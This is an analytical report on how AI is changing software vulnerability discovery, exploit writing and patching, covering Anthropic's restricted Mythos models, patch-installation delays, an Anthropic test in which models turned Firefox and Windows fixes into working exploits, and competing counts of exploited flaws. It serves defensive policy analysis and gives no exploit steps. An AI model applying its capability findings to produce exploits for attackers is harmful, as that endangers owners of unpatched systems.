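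His costs would keep out most amateurs, but organised criminals could pay $70,000 a week. At $2 per victim, as in the earlier example of attackers' economics, a gang would break even at 35,000 victims. Gangs could also share the machines, or buy access from someone who runs the model for many customers. A one-trillion-parameter model would need far less hardware, about a dozen chips at $1,250 a day if costs grew in proportion to size.

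Attackers may also not need the largest models, since DeepSeek's V4-Pro and the small models in AISLE's scanner did useful work for very little money. AISLE's results depended heavily on the program around the model, and such programs are spreading too. Anthropic gives approved security teams the programs its partners built. Cisco has published a specification for building a system like its own, which it meant for defenders but anyone can read.

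The two sides are partly talking about different jobs, finding flaws and writing exploits. Small models in a good program can find many ordinary flaws, so the cost of running a model does little to stop attackers from finding them. None of the small models in AISLE's tests wrote a working exploit for the hard FreeBSD case, so the need for a large model still limits who can write exploits. That limit will weaken as developers fit the same skill into smaller models, and it never applied to governments.

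### Those left out

Anthropic has said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the strongest tools. After the June expansion about 200 organisations had them, or at most one in a thousand of that number.

Anthropic's choice of partners partly answers this objection, because fixes by a few hundred makers of widely used software also protect schools and hospitals outside Glasswing. But hospitals also use patient-record systems from small suppliers, and councils use websites written by local contractors. Until Mythos 5 became available in Claude Security in August, the makers of such software could use the strongest models for security work only if Anthropic picked them.

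The October programme widened access further. According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, regional hospitals and municipal utilities can now apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within a few days. But applicants must prove they have the security controls their tier requires, and someone on staff has to know how to use the model. Organisations with old software and no security team, which Murphy and Stone worry about most, are the least likely to meet either requirement.

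Access also differs by country. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats the Financial Times' list of countries with new partners in June. The list includes Australia, Britain, Canada, several members of the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea, but no country in Africa or Latin America. Even the listed countries depend on decisions by the US government, which helps choose who gets Specialized Access. Its export controls in June led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

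Lambert thinks it is untenable for one private company to determine the security of essential infrastructure around the world. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually take over large projects like Glasswing. Lambert also asks whether organisations could adapt open-weight models to harden their own software. This would help defenders Anthropic doesn't select, and they could do it without permission. But they would have no head start, because attackers can download the same model on the same day.

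## Whether fixes are installed before exploits arrive

Defenders who find flaws quickly can still lose their head start if they install fixes slowly. Someone has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, someone has to write a fix, and the owner of every affected system has to install it. The first two steps usually happen in private, so attackers benefit from delays there only if they find the same flaw themselves. Once the fix is public, owners have to install it before attackers use it to build an exploit.

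### Confirming reports and writing fixes

The encryption library OpenSSL received about nine security reports a month in 2025 and up to 70 a month in 2026. Roughly one in ten described a real flaw. If each report took two hours to check, for example, the monthly work would rise from about 18 hours to as many as 140, which is close to a full-time job. The project would spend about 20 hours checking reports for each real flaw it found.

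The people who send the reports do not pay for that time. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, set out the full cost roughly like this:

cost per accepted fix = (searching + checking + preparing the fix + review and release) ÷ (number of reports × share that are real)

AI makes it easier to search for software flaws, so projects receive more reports. Maintainers have to check the worthless ones too, which increases the average work per accepted fix. Pesoli and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from finding flaws to reviewing and releasing fixes. They expect this to affect open-source projects most, because volunteers don't have more time when more reports arrive.

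Curl's maintainers closed a programme that paid people for reporting real flaws, and HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, also closed one. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes both closures to AI-generated reports arriving faster than people could check them. Ending the payments discourages worthless reports but also good ones. Careful senders don't solve the problem either, since curl's team rejected more than half of the reports it published from Anthropic's scanner.

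A report is easier to check if it comes with proof, such as an input that makes the program crash. Pesoli and colleagues use Firefox as an example of a project that can handle many reports. Mozilla, which makes the browser, connected its AI search for flaws to the system it already used for fuzzing. That system removes duplicates, files each bug, tests the fix and passes it on for release. It helped Mozilla deal with the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found, 180 of them high-severity. But Mozilla has paid staff and had built most of this system before the AI arrived, unlike most open-source projects. Governments may take on some of the sorting. MeriTalk reports that Gold Eagle, a platform for fixing flaws in American critical infrastructure, is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, with AI to pick out the ones that need attention.

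Users usually don't wait long for a fix to be written. According to *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, about 80% of flaws already have a fix on the day they become public, and about 80% of the rest get one within two months. Writing fixes faster still helps, because it shortens the time in which an attacker might find the flaw independently. Speed will matter more from January 2027, when Anthropic starts publishing serious flaws after 30 days whether or not a fix is ready.

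### How long owners take to install a fix

Companies fully fixed only 26% of known-exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to a yearly study of break-ins by the telecoms company Verizon. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026) reports that the study covers the year to October 2025 and examined patching at more than 13,000 organisations. The median time to fix a known-exploited flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43. That median presumably leaves out flaws that an organisation never finished fixing, so the typical delay is probably longer.

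Some of the data came from Qualys, which scans its customers' networks for flaws. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion records, each for one flaw on one machine. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the affected machines still had it, up from 27% a year earlier. About 9% of cases had no prospect of an early fix.

The median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to fixing it stayed at nine days. This is much shorter than Verizon's 43 days, probably because an organisation may fix its first machines in a week and its last one months later. Qualys's customers fixed more flaws than ever in 2025, but they fell behind because the number of cases involving flaws in CISA's catalogue had grown from 69 million to 527 million in four years. That year, organisations fixed 64 million cases before the flaw entered the catalogue, 30% more than the year before,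 but the share fixed that early dropped from 16.6% to 12.1%.

Part of the growth may reflect a longer catalogue and more machines in Qualys's data. Qualys also sells automated patching, so it has a commercial interest in Abbasi's conclusion that extra staff and effort can no longer close the gap. But Verizon's researchers also suggested that the figures may show a "speed of light", or upper speed limit, for any process that depends on people. All of these figures predate Mythos Preview, so they show how owners coped before AI greatly increased the number of fixes.

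Owners often delay installing fixes because of the testing and downtime involved. Hospitals and factories may be able to stop a machine only during a scheduled maintenance period, and the maker of a medical device may not let its owner change the software at all.

Some owners do not know they have the flawed software. After researchers found two critical flaws in PHP in October 2026, US agencies had to look for copies of PHP inside other applications and ask contractors which systems they were responsible for. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies to Fix Critical PHP* (2026), agencies also had to check that each update had reached the machine running the flawed code.

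Old versions of software are even harder to patch. PHP's makers fixed the four versions they supported, and CISA advised anyone using an older one to take it offline until they could upgrade. In ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (2026), an engineer at a security company says that such an upgrade can mean changing the applications that depend on PHP or waiting for their suppliers to do so. Some devices, like the access point Forescout examined, will never get a fix. ExecutiveGov's *Acting Federal CISO Michael Duffy Sets 4 Cyber Priorities* (2026) describes a US government exercise that tested how quickly agencies could deal with unsupported devices at the edge of their networks using their existing money and staff.

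### How quickly a fix becomes an exploit

In June 2026 Anthropic tested how quickly its models could work backwards from a fix to an exploit (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*). The test used 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 to the Windows kernel. For Firefox, the models saw the change to the source code but not the private bug report. For Windows, whose source code is secret, they had only what an attacker could get on the day of the update.

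The models had three attempts at each step. They first had to crash the old version of the program in a way that did not affect the fixed one, to show that they had understood the right flaw. Then they had to turn the crash into a working exploit. For Firefox, this meant reading a secret file that a web page's code should not be able to reach. For Windows, it meant going from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. The table compares Mythos Preview with the next best model, Opus 4.8, which was tested without its usual safeguards.

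| Result | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crashes, out of 18 fixes | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows: crashes, out of 21 fixes | 15 | 18 |
| Windows: working exploits | 0 | 8 |

Mythos Preview took just under an hour to produce its first Firefox exploit and about 12 hours to produce all eight. Its Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each, and Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reports that the slowest took 5.7 hours. Human specialists have usually been much slower. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 known flaws took a month or more to exploit.

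Firefox users also face a delay they cannot shorten, because Mozilla publishes each change to its source code before it releases the browser version that contains it. For the 18 fixes in the Firefox test, the median wait was 19 days. Mythos Preview could have had its first exploit 18 days before anyone could install the fix. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from about once a month to about once a week.

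Windows updates give users the fix at the same time as they give attackers a clue to the flaw, but the exploits would still have arrived before the fixes were installed. Under Microsoft's managed update service, a fix typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's enrolled devices, and the service forces a restart only on day 11. Owners who prioritise updates by Microsoft's ratings may install some fixes even later. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those and used one rated "unlikely" to take full control of the machine.

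More than half of the fixes in each group did not lead to an exploit, though an attacker could pay for more than three attempts. The Firefox tests again used the JavaScript engine on its own. All the Windows flaws require the attacker to already be able to run programs on the machine, so they would help an intruder inside a network but would not let one in. A real attacker also has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The test shows that writing the exploit no longer has to take weeks, but a whole attack may still take much longer.

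Attackers who cannot get Mythos Preview could probably have turned a few fixes into exploits by June if they were able to run the open-weight GLM-5.2. By then, according to CAISI, that model had hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which produced one Firefox exploit.

### When attackers start using a flaw

VulnCheck, the company that tracks exploited flaws, measures the time between the publication of a flaw's CVE entry and the first known attack. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that the median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. This looks like strong evidence that attackers are speeding up, but the median describes few actual flaws. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) divides up the 884 flaws that the company first saw exploited in 2025:

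| First known attack | Flaws |
|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 254 |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 |
| More than a year after | 320 |
| Flaw had no published entry | 2 |

Attackers began exploiting more than a quarter of the flaws before most owners could have heard of them, and more than a third only after a year. The median falls between these groups, where attacks began on fewer than one flaw a day, so a few dozen flaws moving from one side of it to the other could shift it by 40 days.

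Other measures in the same data barely changed. Attackers exploited roughly 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024, and the share exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%. Garrity concludes that attackers are reaching known flaws faster overall, but early exploitation is holding steady. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counts the days until CISA lists a serious flaw and found that the median fell from 8.5 to 5.0 during 2025. Its figure is much lower than VulnCheck's, apparently because it focuses on newly published flaws and leaves out old ones that attackers return to.

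According to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, Verizon announced that AI was shrinking defenders' time from "months to mere hours". Anthropic's test supports this for how soon an exploit can exist, but VulnCheck's figures do not support it for when someone first sees an attack. Attackers may not have had strong enough models in the first half of 2026, or they may already have had exploits and not needed new ones. Some attacks also go unnoticed for months, which makes the recorded delay longer than the real one.

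### A hypothetical example

A simple example shows how much depends on whether the attackers' delay will fall much further. Suppose owners install a fix on half of the remaining unpatched systems every *h* days. The share still exposed when an exploit arrives on day *t* is

(1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

The table sets *h* at 30 days. Its last column shows how quickly owners would have to patch to keep the exposed share at 6%.

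| Exploit arrives | Share of systems exposed | Time to patch half the remaining systems, to stay at 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Day 120 | 6% | 30 days |
| Day 80 | 16% | 20 days |
| Day 1 | 98% | 6 hours |

Cutting the time before an exploit arrives from 120 days to 80 more than doubles the exposed share, but owners could make up for it by patching 1.5 times as fast. For an exploit that arrives on the first day, they would have to patch 120 times as fast, which no organisation that tests its updates by hand could do.

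Owners do not patch at a constant rate. Qualys's figure of 35% still open after 28 days would fit a halving time of about 18 days, and at that pace only about 1% of cases would be open on day 120. But Qualys found 9% with no early prospect of a fix. Those owners were already exposed when attackers took four months to build an exploit, so getting exploits sooner barely changes whether an attacker could break in. Faster exploits do the most harm to owners who patch within a few weeks, because they used to be safe by the time an exploit appeared. For owners who never patch, the danger AI adds is that more attackers will try to break in.

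The example also does not cover flaws that attackers use on or before the day of publication, because nobody can install a fix in time. These make up about a quarter of the flaws in VulnCheck's data, and faster patching could only limit the damage from them.

### Two mathematical models of the race

Andrew Lohn and Krystal Jackson at CSET built a more careful version of this calculation in 2022, before AI could write exploits like these. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* multiplies two quantities for each day after a flaw becomes public:

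exposed share = share of systems without the fix × chance that an exploit exists

Lohn and Jackson used earlier studies to estimate how quickly owners patch and how quickly exploits appear. Owners had patched half of their systems after about 100 days, and about half of all flaws had an exploit within 50 days. Lohn and Jackson focused on the minority of flaws that become public before a fix is ready. The share of systems exposed rises quickly at first, because exploits appear faster than owners patch. It peaks at 41% on day 55 and then falls slowly, to 8.5% after a year.

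They then changed one delay at a time. If programmers wrote fixes instantly, the peak would fall by only about 13%. If owners installed fixes five times faster, it would fall by about 25%, and the improvement by day 100 would be far larger. If AI wrote both exploits and fixes instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without AI, because every flaw would have an exploit from the start while half the systems would still lack the fix. Without AI, by their formula, only about 62% of flaws would have an exploit by that day.

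Slow installation drives these results. Lohn and Jackson assume that owners would install fixes no faster even if attackers became much faster, which may be too pessimistic for the most dangerous flaws. Under this assumption, 82% of systems would still lack a fix after 28 days, while Qualys found that 35% did for flaws that CISA had listed. Faster installation would lower all their estimates of exposure, but writing patches would still not be the main problem, since most flaws have a fix by the time they become public.

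*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, October 2026) reached a different conclusion by treating the defenders' work as a queue. In its model, new flaws appear at a steady rate, and defenders find each one after a random delay and repair them in the order they found them. Until a flaw is repaired, each attacker who uses it draws in others, much as an infected person passes on a disease. Attackers leave after using the flaw.

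The number of attackers per flaw therefore grows at the rate at which each one attracts others minus the rate at which they leave. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if this growth is slower than the defenders' discovery of flaws and also slower than their spare patching capacity, meaning the rate at which they can patch minus the rate at which new flaws appear. Cosandal and colleagues give an example in which AI doubles the abilities of both sides:

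| Rate per unit of time | Without AI | AI doubles both sides' speed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in attackers | 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55 |
| Defenders' discovery | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Spare patching capacity | 1.00 − 0.80 = 0.20 | 2.00 − 0.80 = 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | unbounded |

Patching becomes fast enough, but attackers now multiply faster than defenders find flaws. A few flaws stay hidden for a very long time, and the number of attackers on those grows so large that the average across all flaws is unbounded, even though not every flaw leads to endless attacks.

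This result depends on attackers attracting more attackers, and on AI doubling the rate at which they arrive without changing how long they take to use the flaw and leave. If they also left twice as fast, their growth rate would be 0.30, below the discovery rate of 0.50, and the same formula would give about 7 exploits per flaw, fewer than the original 34. Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which attackers' interest in a flaw fades over time. In that version, the number of attackers cannot grow forever and the average stays finite.

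The two models lead to different conclusions about the main obstacle because they treat installation differently. Lohn and Jackson separate writing a fix from installing it, and assume that installation continues at its old pace. Cosandal and colleagues combine the two into one rate and assume that AI doubles it. If AI doubled only the discovery rate in their example, patching would be the slower of the defenders' two tasks, as Lohn and Jackson would expect. Verizon's and Qualys's figures give little reason to think that installation speeds up whenever discovery does, so Lohn and Jackson's 2022 assumption looks closer to present conditions. The queue model is still useful for studying what happens when the number of fixes rises.

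### The "patch wave" and shorter deadlines

Britain's NCSC has warned organisations to expect a "patch wave", a large number of security updates arriving in a short time. Even a modest wave could cause long delays. In the queue example without AI, defenders can patch one flaw per unit of time and 0.8 new ones arrive, so the average flaw takes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 units of time to go from discovery to repair. If arrivals rise by an eighth, to 0.9, that time doubles to 10. If they reach 1, the backlog grows without limit. An organisation whose staff are already busy therefore has to patch faster or decide which fixes to delay.

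CISA's directive of June 2026 does both. Federal deadlines used to average two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). Agencies now ask four questions about each flaw:

- Can people reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw in the known-exploited catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate the whole exploit?
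- Would the attacker gain total control, or only partial control?

The answers determine the deadline, which ranges from three days for the most dangerous flaws to no fixed date for the least dangerous, according to the security company Tenable. Federal News Network says that meeting three of the criteria is enough for the three-day deadline, while the example in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* meets all four. Agencies must also check for a break-in, because a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

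CISA tried the rules on one agency's flaws and found that 1% would need a fix within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, hopes the time saved on the flaws that can wait will let agencies fix the urgent ones quickly enough. This is a sensible answer to a patch wave if agencies can tell which flaws are dangerous. But the rules depend partly on the catalogue, which is incomplete. Garrity reports that in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a legal commentary, adds that agencies may struggle to establish whether an attacker could automate an exploit, and that the directive does not cover flaws without a patch.

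CISA applied the short deadline to the PHP flaws. On 21 October, the day the fix came out, it urged everyone to patch. It added the flaws to its catalogue on 26 October and gave agencies until 29 October, three days after the listing but eight after the fix. Mythos Preview needed less than a day for each Windows exploit in Anthropic's test, so even an agency that meets such a deadline could be exposed for a week.

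Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue at CISA, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline, and lawyers at Mondaq call the timetable "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Agencies generally have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new deadlines. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (2026) reports that CISA will reconsider the deadlines every year.

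The directive binds only federal civilian agencies, though CISA encourages hospitals, utilities and local governments to follow it, and India and Britain have published similar guidance. Xiao and colleagues think reducing the number of flaws would be a more lasting solution than setting patching deadlines. They recommend rewriting important code in languages that prevent memory errors and adding protections that block whole types of exploit. Both would reduce the number of urgent updates, but owners would still have to install the rewritten software.

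## Counts of disclosed and exploited flaws in 2025 and 2026

If AI speeds up both the discovery of flaws and attacks on them, public counts of flaws should rise, and in 2026 they did. By mid-November, organisations had published about 100,000 CVE entries for the year, more than twice the 2025 total. Counts of exploited flaws also rose, but the size of the increase depends heavily on who is counting and what evidence they accept.

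### Disclosed flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both disclosures and attacks. The group counted 5,045 new CVE entries in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. In October the US National Vulnerability Database received nearly 17,500 entries, about four times as many as a year earlier, according to International Business Times' *'Patchpocalypse'* (2026).

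In June, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecast about 66,000 CVEs (publicly catalogued flaws) for 2026 (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026), but CISA had counted more than 67,000 by late September. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck's total reached 100,222 on 13 November. Another public counter, CVE.ICU, stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

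Josh Bressers, who coordinates disclosure at VulnCheck, says AI is behind most of the growth. Anthropic's models directly account for only about 0.5% of the year's CVE entries, by VulnCheck's count. Software makers are searching their own code. One Chrome update in July fixed 433 flaws, compared with 11 in a similar update a year earlier, and Google had found 401 of the 433 itself, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026).

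The rise in disclosed flaws is clearest in Microsoft's monthly releases. The company fixed about 100 flaws a month before June 2026, 622 in July, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 1,093 in the November release and more than 5,100 for the year, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (2026) counts 1,235 in the same release.

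Some of the growth comes from changes in record-keeping. GitHub and VulnCheck have been adding old flaws to the public list. More organisations are also allowed to issue CVE numbers than before, so the totals now include flaws that would once have gone unnumbered. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which uses the security company's own collection of disclosures, found 21,667 disclosures in the first half of 2026, only 8% more than in the previous period, while VulnCheck's data show CVE entries rising 45% over the previous half-year. But Microsoft was already numbering its own flaws, so changes in who may issue numbers cannot explain a tenfold rise there.

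### Exploited flaws

Google recorded 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The monthly rate rose by two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Google counted only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the period, according to Greig's *Google* (2026). Among flaws that Google rates as high-risk, 28 were exploited in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, a fourfold increase in the monthly rate.

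Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. If Google's totals include all of them, they made up about 96 of the 127 exploited flaws in 2025 and 88 of the 141 in eight months of 2026. The rest, the N-days, rose from about 31 to 53, so their monthly rate was about two and a half times as high. The split is approximate because the averages are rounded, but it is consistent with Google's view that N-days account for most of the growth. Google's researchers suggest it is "possible" that attackers are using AI to study patches and published attack code.

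Cisco's Talos unit found a smaller rise, with CVE entries up 105% in a year and known-exploited flaws up 37% (Dontje). CISA's catalogue seems to have grown less. It gained 217 flaws by 10 November, about 5% above its 2025 pace, so Talos may have used a different list or period.

The pace of additions changed in the summer of 2026, which yearly totals don't show. VulnCheck's longer catalogue gained 495 flaws in the first half of the year, and Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports a total of 1,363 by mid-November. Flashpoint reports 82 additions to CISA's list in the first half. The last row of the table shows the later totals minus the first-half figures.

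| Period | VulnCheck's additions | Per month | CISA's additions | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 884 | 74 | about 240 | 20 |
| January to June 2026 | 495 | 83 | 82 | 14 |
| July to mid-November 2026 | 868 | about 190 | 135 | about 31 |

In July, Business Standard reported no rise in CISA's catalogue, and Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro said there were no numbers "to back up the doom and gloom prophets". Since then, both catalogues have grown more than twice as fast as in the first half of the year.

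The size of that jump is uncertain because the rows may not count the same thing. The 495 are flaws whose first evidence of attack appeared in those six months, while the 1,363 may include older attacks that VulnCheck recorded late. In May, VulnCheck's *Quantifying 2026 Routinely Targeted Vulnerabilities (So Far)* (Condon, 2026) reported that new exploited flaws were up 59% on the same period of 2025, but the company's half-year totals imply a rise of about 14%. VulnCheck also runs decoy systems and adds the attacks they record to its list, so its count rises when it monitors more. Still, the increase is probably real, because two catalogues with different rules both sped up.

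The increase seems to have come mostly after August. Zero Day Clock, a website that combines VulnCheck's and CISA's catalogues with two European ones, had 674 new listings for the first eight months of 2026. That is about 84 a month, hardly more than VulnCheck's pace in the first half.

### Why one exploited share is six times another

Google found that attackers had exploited 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, while VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%. Both firms divide by roughly the same list of CVE entries, so the difference must come from which flaws they count as exploited. This is easier to see in the 2025 figures, because the year is complete and VulnCheck separates new flaws from old ones. VulnCheck (2026) reports that 47.7% of the flaws it added to its exploited list in 2025 had 2025 CVE numbers.

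| Flaws counted as exploited in 2025 | Number | Share of the year's 48,150 CVE entries |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, flaws of any age | 884 | 1.8% |
| VulnCheck, flaws with 2025 numbers | about 420 | 0.9% |
| Google, flaws disclosed and exploited in 2025 | 127 | 0.26% |

VulnCheck's 1.4% for 2026 is the number of exploited flaws of any age divided by the number of new flaws. About half of the exploited flaws were published in earlier years, so the figure overstates the share of new flaws that attackers used. Leaving out the older flaws cuts VulnCheck's 2025 share in half.

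VulnCheck's remaining total is more than three times Google's, probably because VulnCheck accepts evidence from many more places. In the first half of 2026, 79 organisations were the first to report an attack on at least one flaw in its catalogue. A third of the exploited flaws, 163 of 495, were in systems for managing websites, many of them in WordPress add-ons. Patchstack and Wordfence, two companies that protect WordPress sites, supplied 90 of the first reports, while CISA supplied 19. Google's total may be smaller because Google applies a stricter test or sees fewer attacks on small websites.

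Other lists fall in between. Flashpoint counted 239 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Cybernews' *Exploited vulnerabilities reveal hackers' push for control* reports Microsoft's estimate that attackers have exploited about 2,000 of the nearly 383,000 flaws disclosed since 1999, or 0.5%. CISA's 217 additions are about 0.23% of the 95,000 entries published by 10 November. This matches Google's share only by coincidence, because CISA also adds old flaws.

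Zero Day Clock does not calculate the share of published flaws that are exploited, on the grounds that the spread of CVE numbering raises the count of published flaws but not of exploited ones, so the share would fall even if attackers and defenders behaved exactly as before.

### A smaller share of a larger number

The number of exploited flaws depends on two quantities:

exploited flaws = share exploited × flaws disclosed

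If disclosures double and the share of disclosed flaws that are exploited falls by a quarter, attackers will still be using 50% more flaws. Something similar happened in Google's data, where the share fell from about 0.26% in 2025, when 127 flaws were exploited, to 0.23%, while the monthly number of exploited flaws rose by two-thirds. In the Talos figures, the share fell by a third and the number of exploited flaws rose by more than a third.

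VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) shows that the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited also fell, from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% a year later. The share was still about 1.4% in mid-November, but disclosures had grown enormously since June, so attackers were using far more flaws.

The share of disclosed flaws that need quick action is more useful for planning repairs than the total. FIRST found in June that this share was steady, and it expected teams that patch live systems to have a stable workload through the end of 2026. It also argued that the workload depends more on how many different products an organisation runs than on how many flaws each one has. The later jump in disclosures makes the forecast look optimistic, since a steady share of a much larger total is more work.

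Even a correct count of exploited flaws does not measure the number of attacks. Help Net Security's *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (2026) reports that attempts to steal passwords, cloud keys and similar secrets by exploiting flaws rose from about 17,000 in July to 99,000 in October on VulnCheck's decoys. Attackers used one flaw in Next.js, a tool for building websites, in 68,000 of October's attempts, but a catalogue counts it once. Medium-severity flaws were 6% of the flaws used for this kind of theft but accounted for 23% of the attempts.

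Counts of attempted attacks also don't show how many victims there were, because a few attackers can make many attempts by scanning automatically, and attacks on decoys have no real victims. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses over 23 days on VulnCheck's decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free medical records system.

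### What the counts leave out

Evidence of attacks arrives late. In 2025, attackers had used only 38% of VulnCheck's newly exploited flaws within a month of publication. If the same is true of flaws published in October 2026, a count taken in November would include less than 40% of those that attackers will eventually use. Garrity therefore thinks it is too early to say whether exploitation will follow the growth in disclosures or level off. The delay also makes recent months look safer than they were. Google had only weeks to collect evidence for its August 2026 count, but at least nine months for its 2025 count.

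Some attacks never reach a catalogue, partly because decoys mostly catch broad scans. Zero Day Clock reports that the decoys it relies on have recorded attacks on only a quarter of the flaws in the exploited catalogues. The share is 45% for flaws in network devices, 2% for those in operating systems and zero for those in Apple products. Conversely, VulnCheck's OpenEMR decoys recorded attacks on eight flaws, none of which was in CISA's catalogue on 4 December. Attackers began using five of the eight within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers.

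Many flaws never receive a CVE number. Cloud companies often fix a flaw on their own servers without requesting one, according to Google's researchers, because customers have nothing to install. These repairs are among the fastest that defenders make, but no count includes them. The counts also omit some openings for attackers, because flaws in the short-lived programs that AI writes on request never enter a public list, according to FIRST's forecast.

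Staffing also affects the totals, since people still have to check flaws and write the entries. According to FIRST, a dip in published flaws often means that staff were on holiday or ill.

The catalogues of exploited flaws also don't record whether the attacker used AI. A sharp rise in the number of flaws listed could therefore come from AI, from criminals hiring more people, or from better detection.

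### Flaws that AI found

In July 2026 Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that the list combined Garrity's record of Anthropic's findings with data from a Berkeley research project. Garrity concluded that flaws found by AI were no more likely to attract attackers than others, because the share exploited among all flaws was 1.4%.

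That comparison is imperfect because the 1.4% includes attacks on old flaws, whereas most of the flaws credited to AI were probably recent. Of the 495 flaws newly exploited in the first half of 2026, 148 were more than a year old. Attackers had used about 200 within a month of publication, and at most about 345 within a year. Dividing those two figures by the roughly 35,000 CVE entries of that half-year gives a share of between 0.6% and 1% for recent flaws. The 1.3% for flaws credited to AI is somewhat higher, but 14 cases are too few to be sure of a difference, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

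A somewhat higher rate would fit Google's findings on the kinds of flaws AI discovers. Half of the flaws that Google identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run programs remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Attackers favour this type, according to Microsoft's figures. Google attributes the difference largely to researchers often pointing their AI tools at important systems, rather than to the tools themselves. In one case, an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust, a product for managing remote access. Google saw one group of attackers exploit the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more groups within a week.

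By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. At VulnCheck's overall rate of 1.4%, the number would have been about six, and at Google's 0.23%, about one. These flaws therefore look safer than average by VulnCheck's rate and more dangerous by Google's, though many had been public for only a few weeks.

These samples are also only a small part of what AI has found. CVE entries have no standard label for AI, so AI gets credit only if the finder mentions it. The 1,061 credited flaws were about 3% of those published in the first half of the year, although Bressers thinks AI is behind most of the recent growth. Tracing even one company's discoveries is difficult. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 733 advisories for its findings, including some numbered under GitHub's separate system, and VulnCheck could trace 442 CVE numbers.

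### What each side can claim

People who expect attackers to gain first can point to the rise in exploited N-days, which fits the argument that AI helps attackers turn published fixes into exploits. Childs (2026) made the same point in *The November 2026 Security Update Review* about Microsoft's November release, in which only one of the flaws was already under attack. Childs called this encouraging but warned that it meant fewer zero-days, not less exploitation, because AI is better at working backwards from patches than at finding and exploiting flaws in closed-source software. Google's figures do show zero-days rising, so the shift is in N-days' share of exploited flaws.

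The data do not show that AI has ended attackers' shortage of labour, which Chauvin expects it to do. According to Zero Day Clock, attackers use about 2.7% of critical flaws within 90 days of publication and 0.9% of those rated one level lower. If AI could exploit almost any serious flaw with little effort and attackers wanted to exploit them all, those percentages should rise steeply. They are a better test than the number of disclosures, which does not measure what attackers do.

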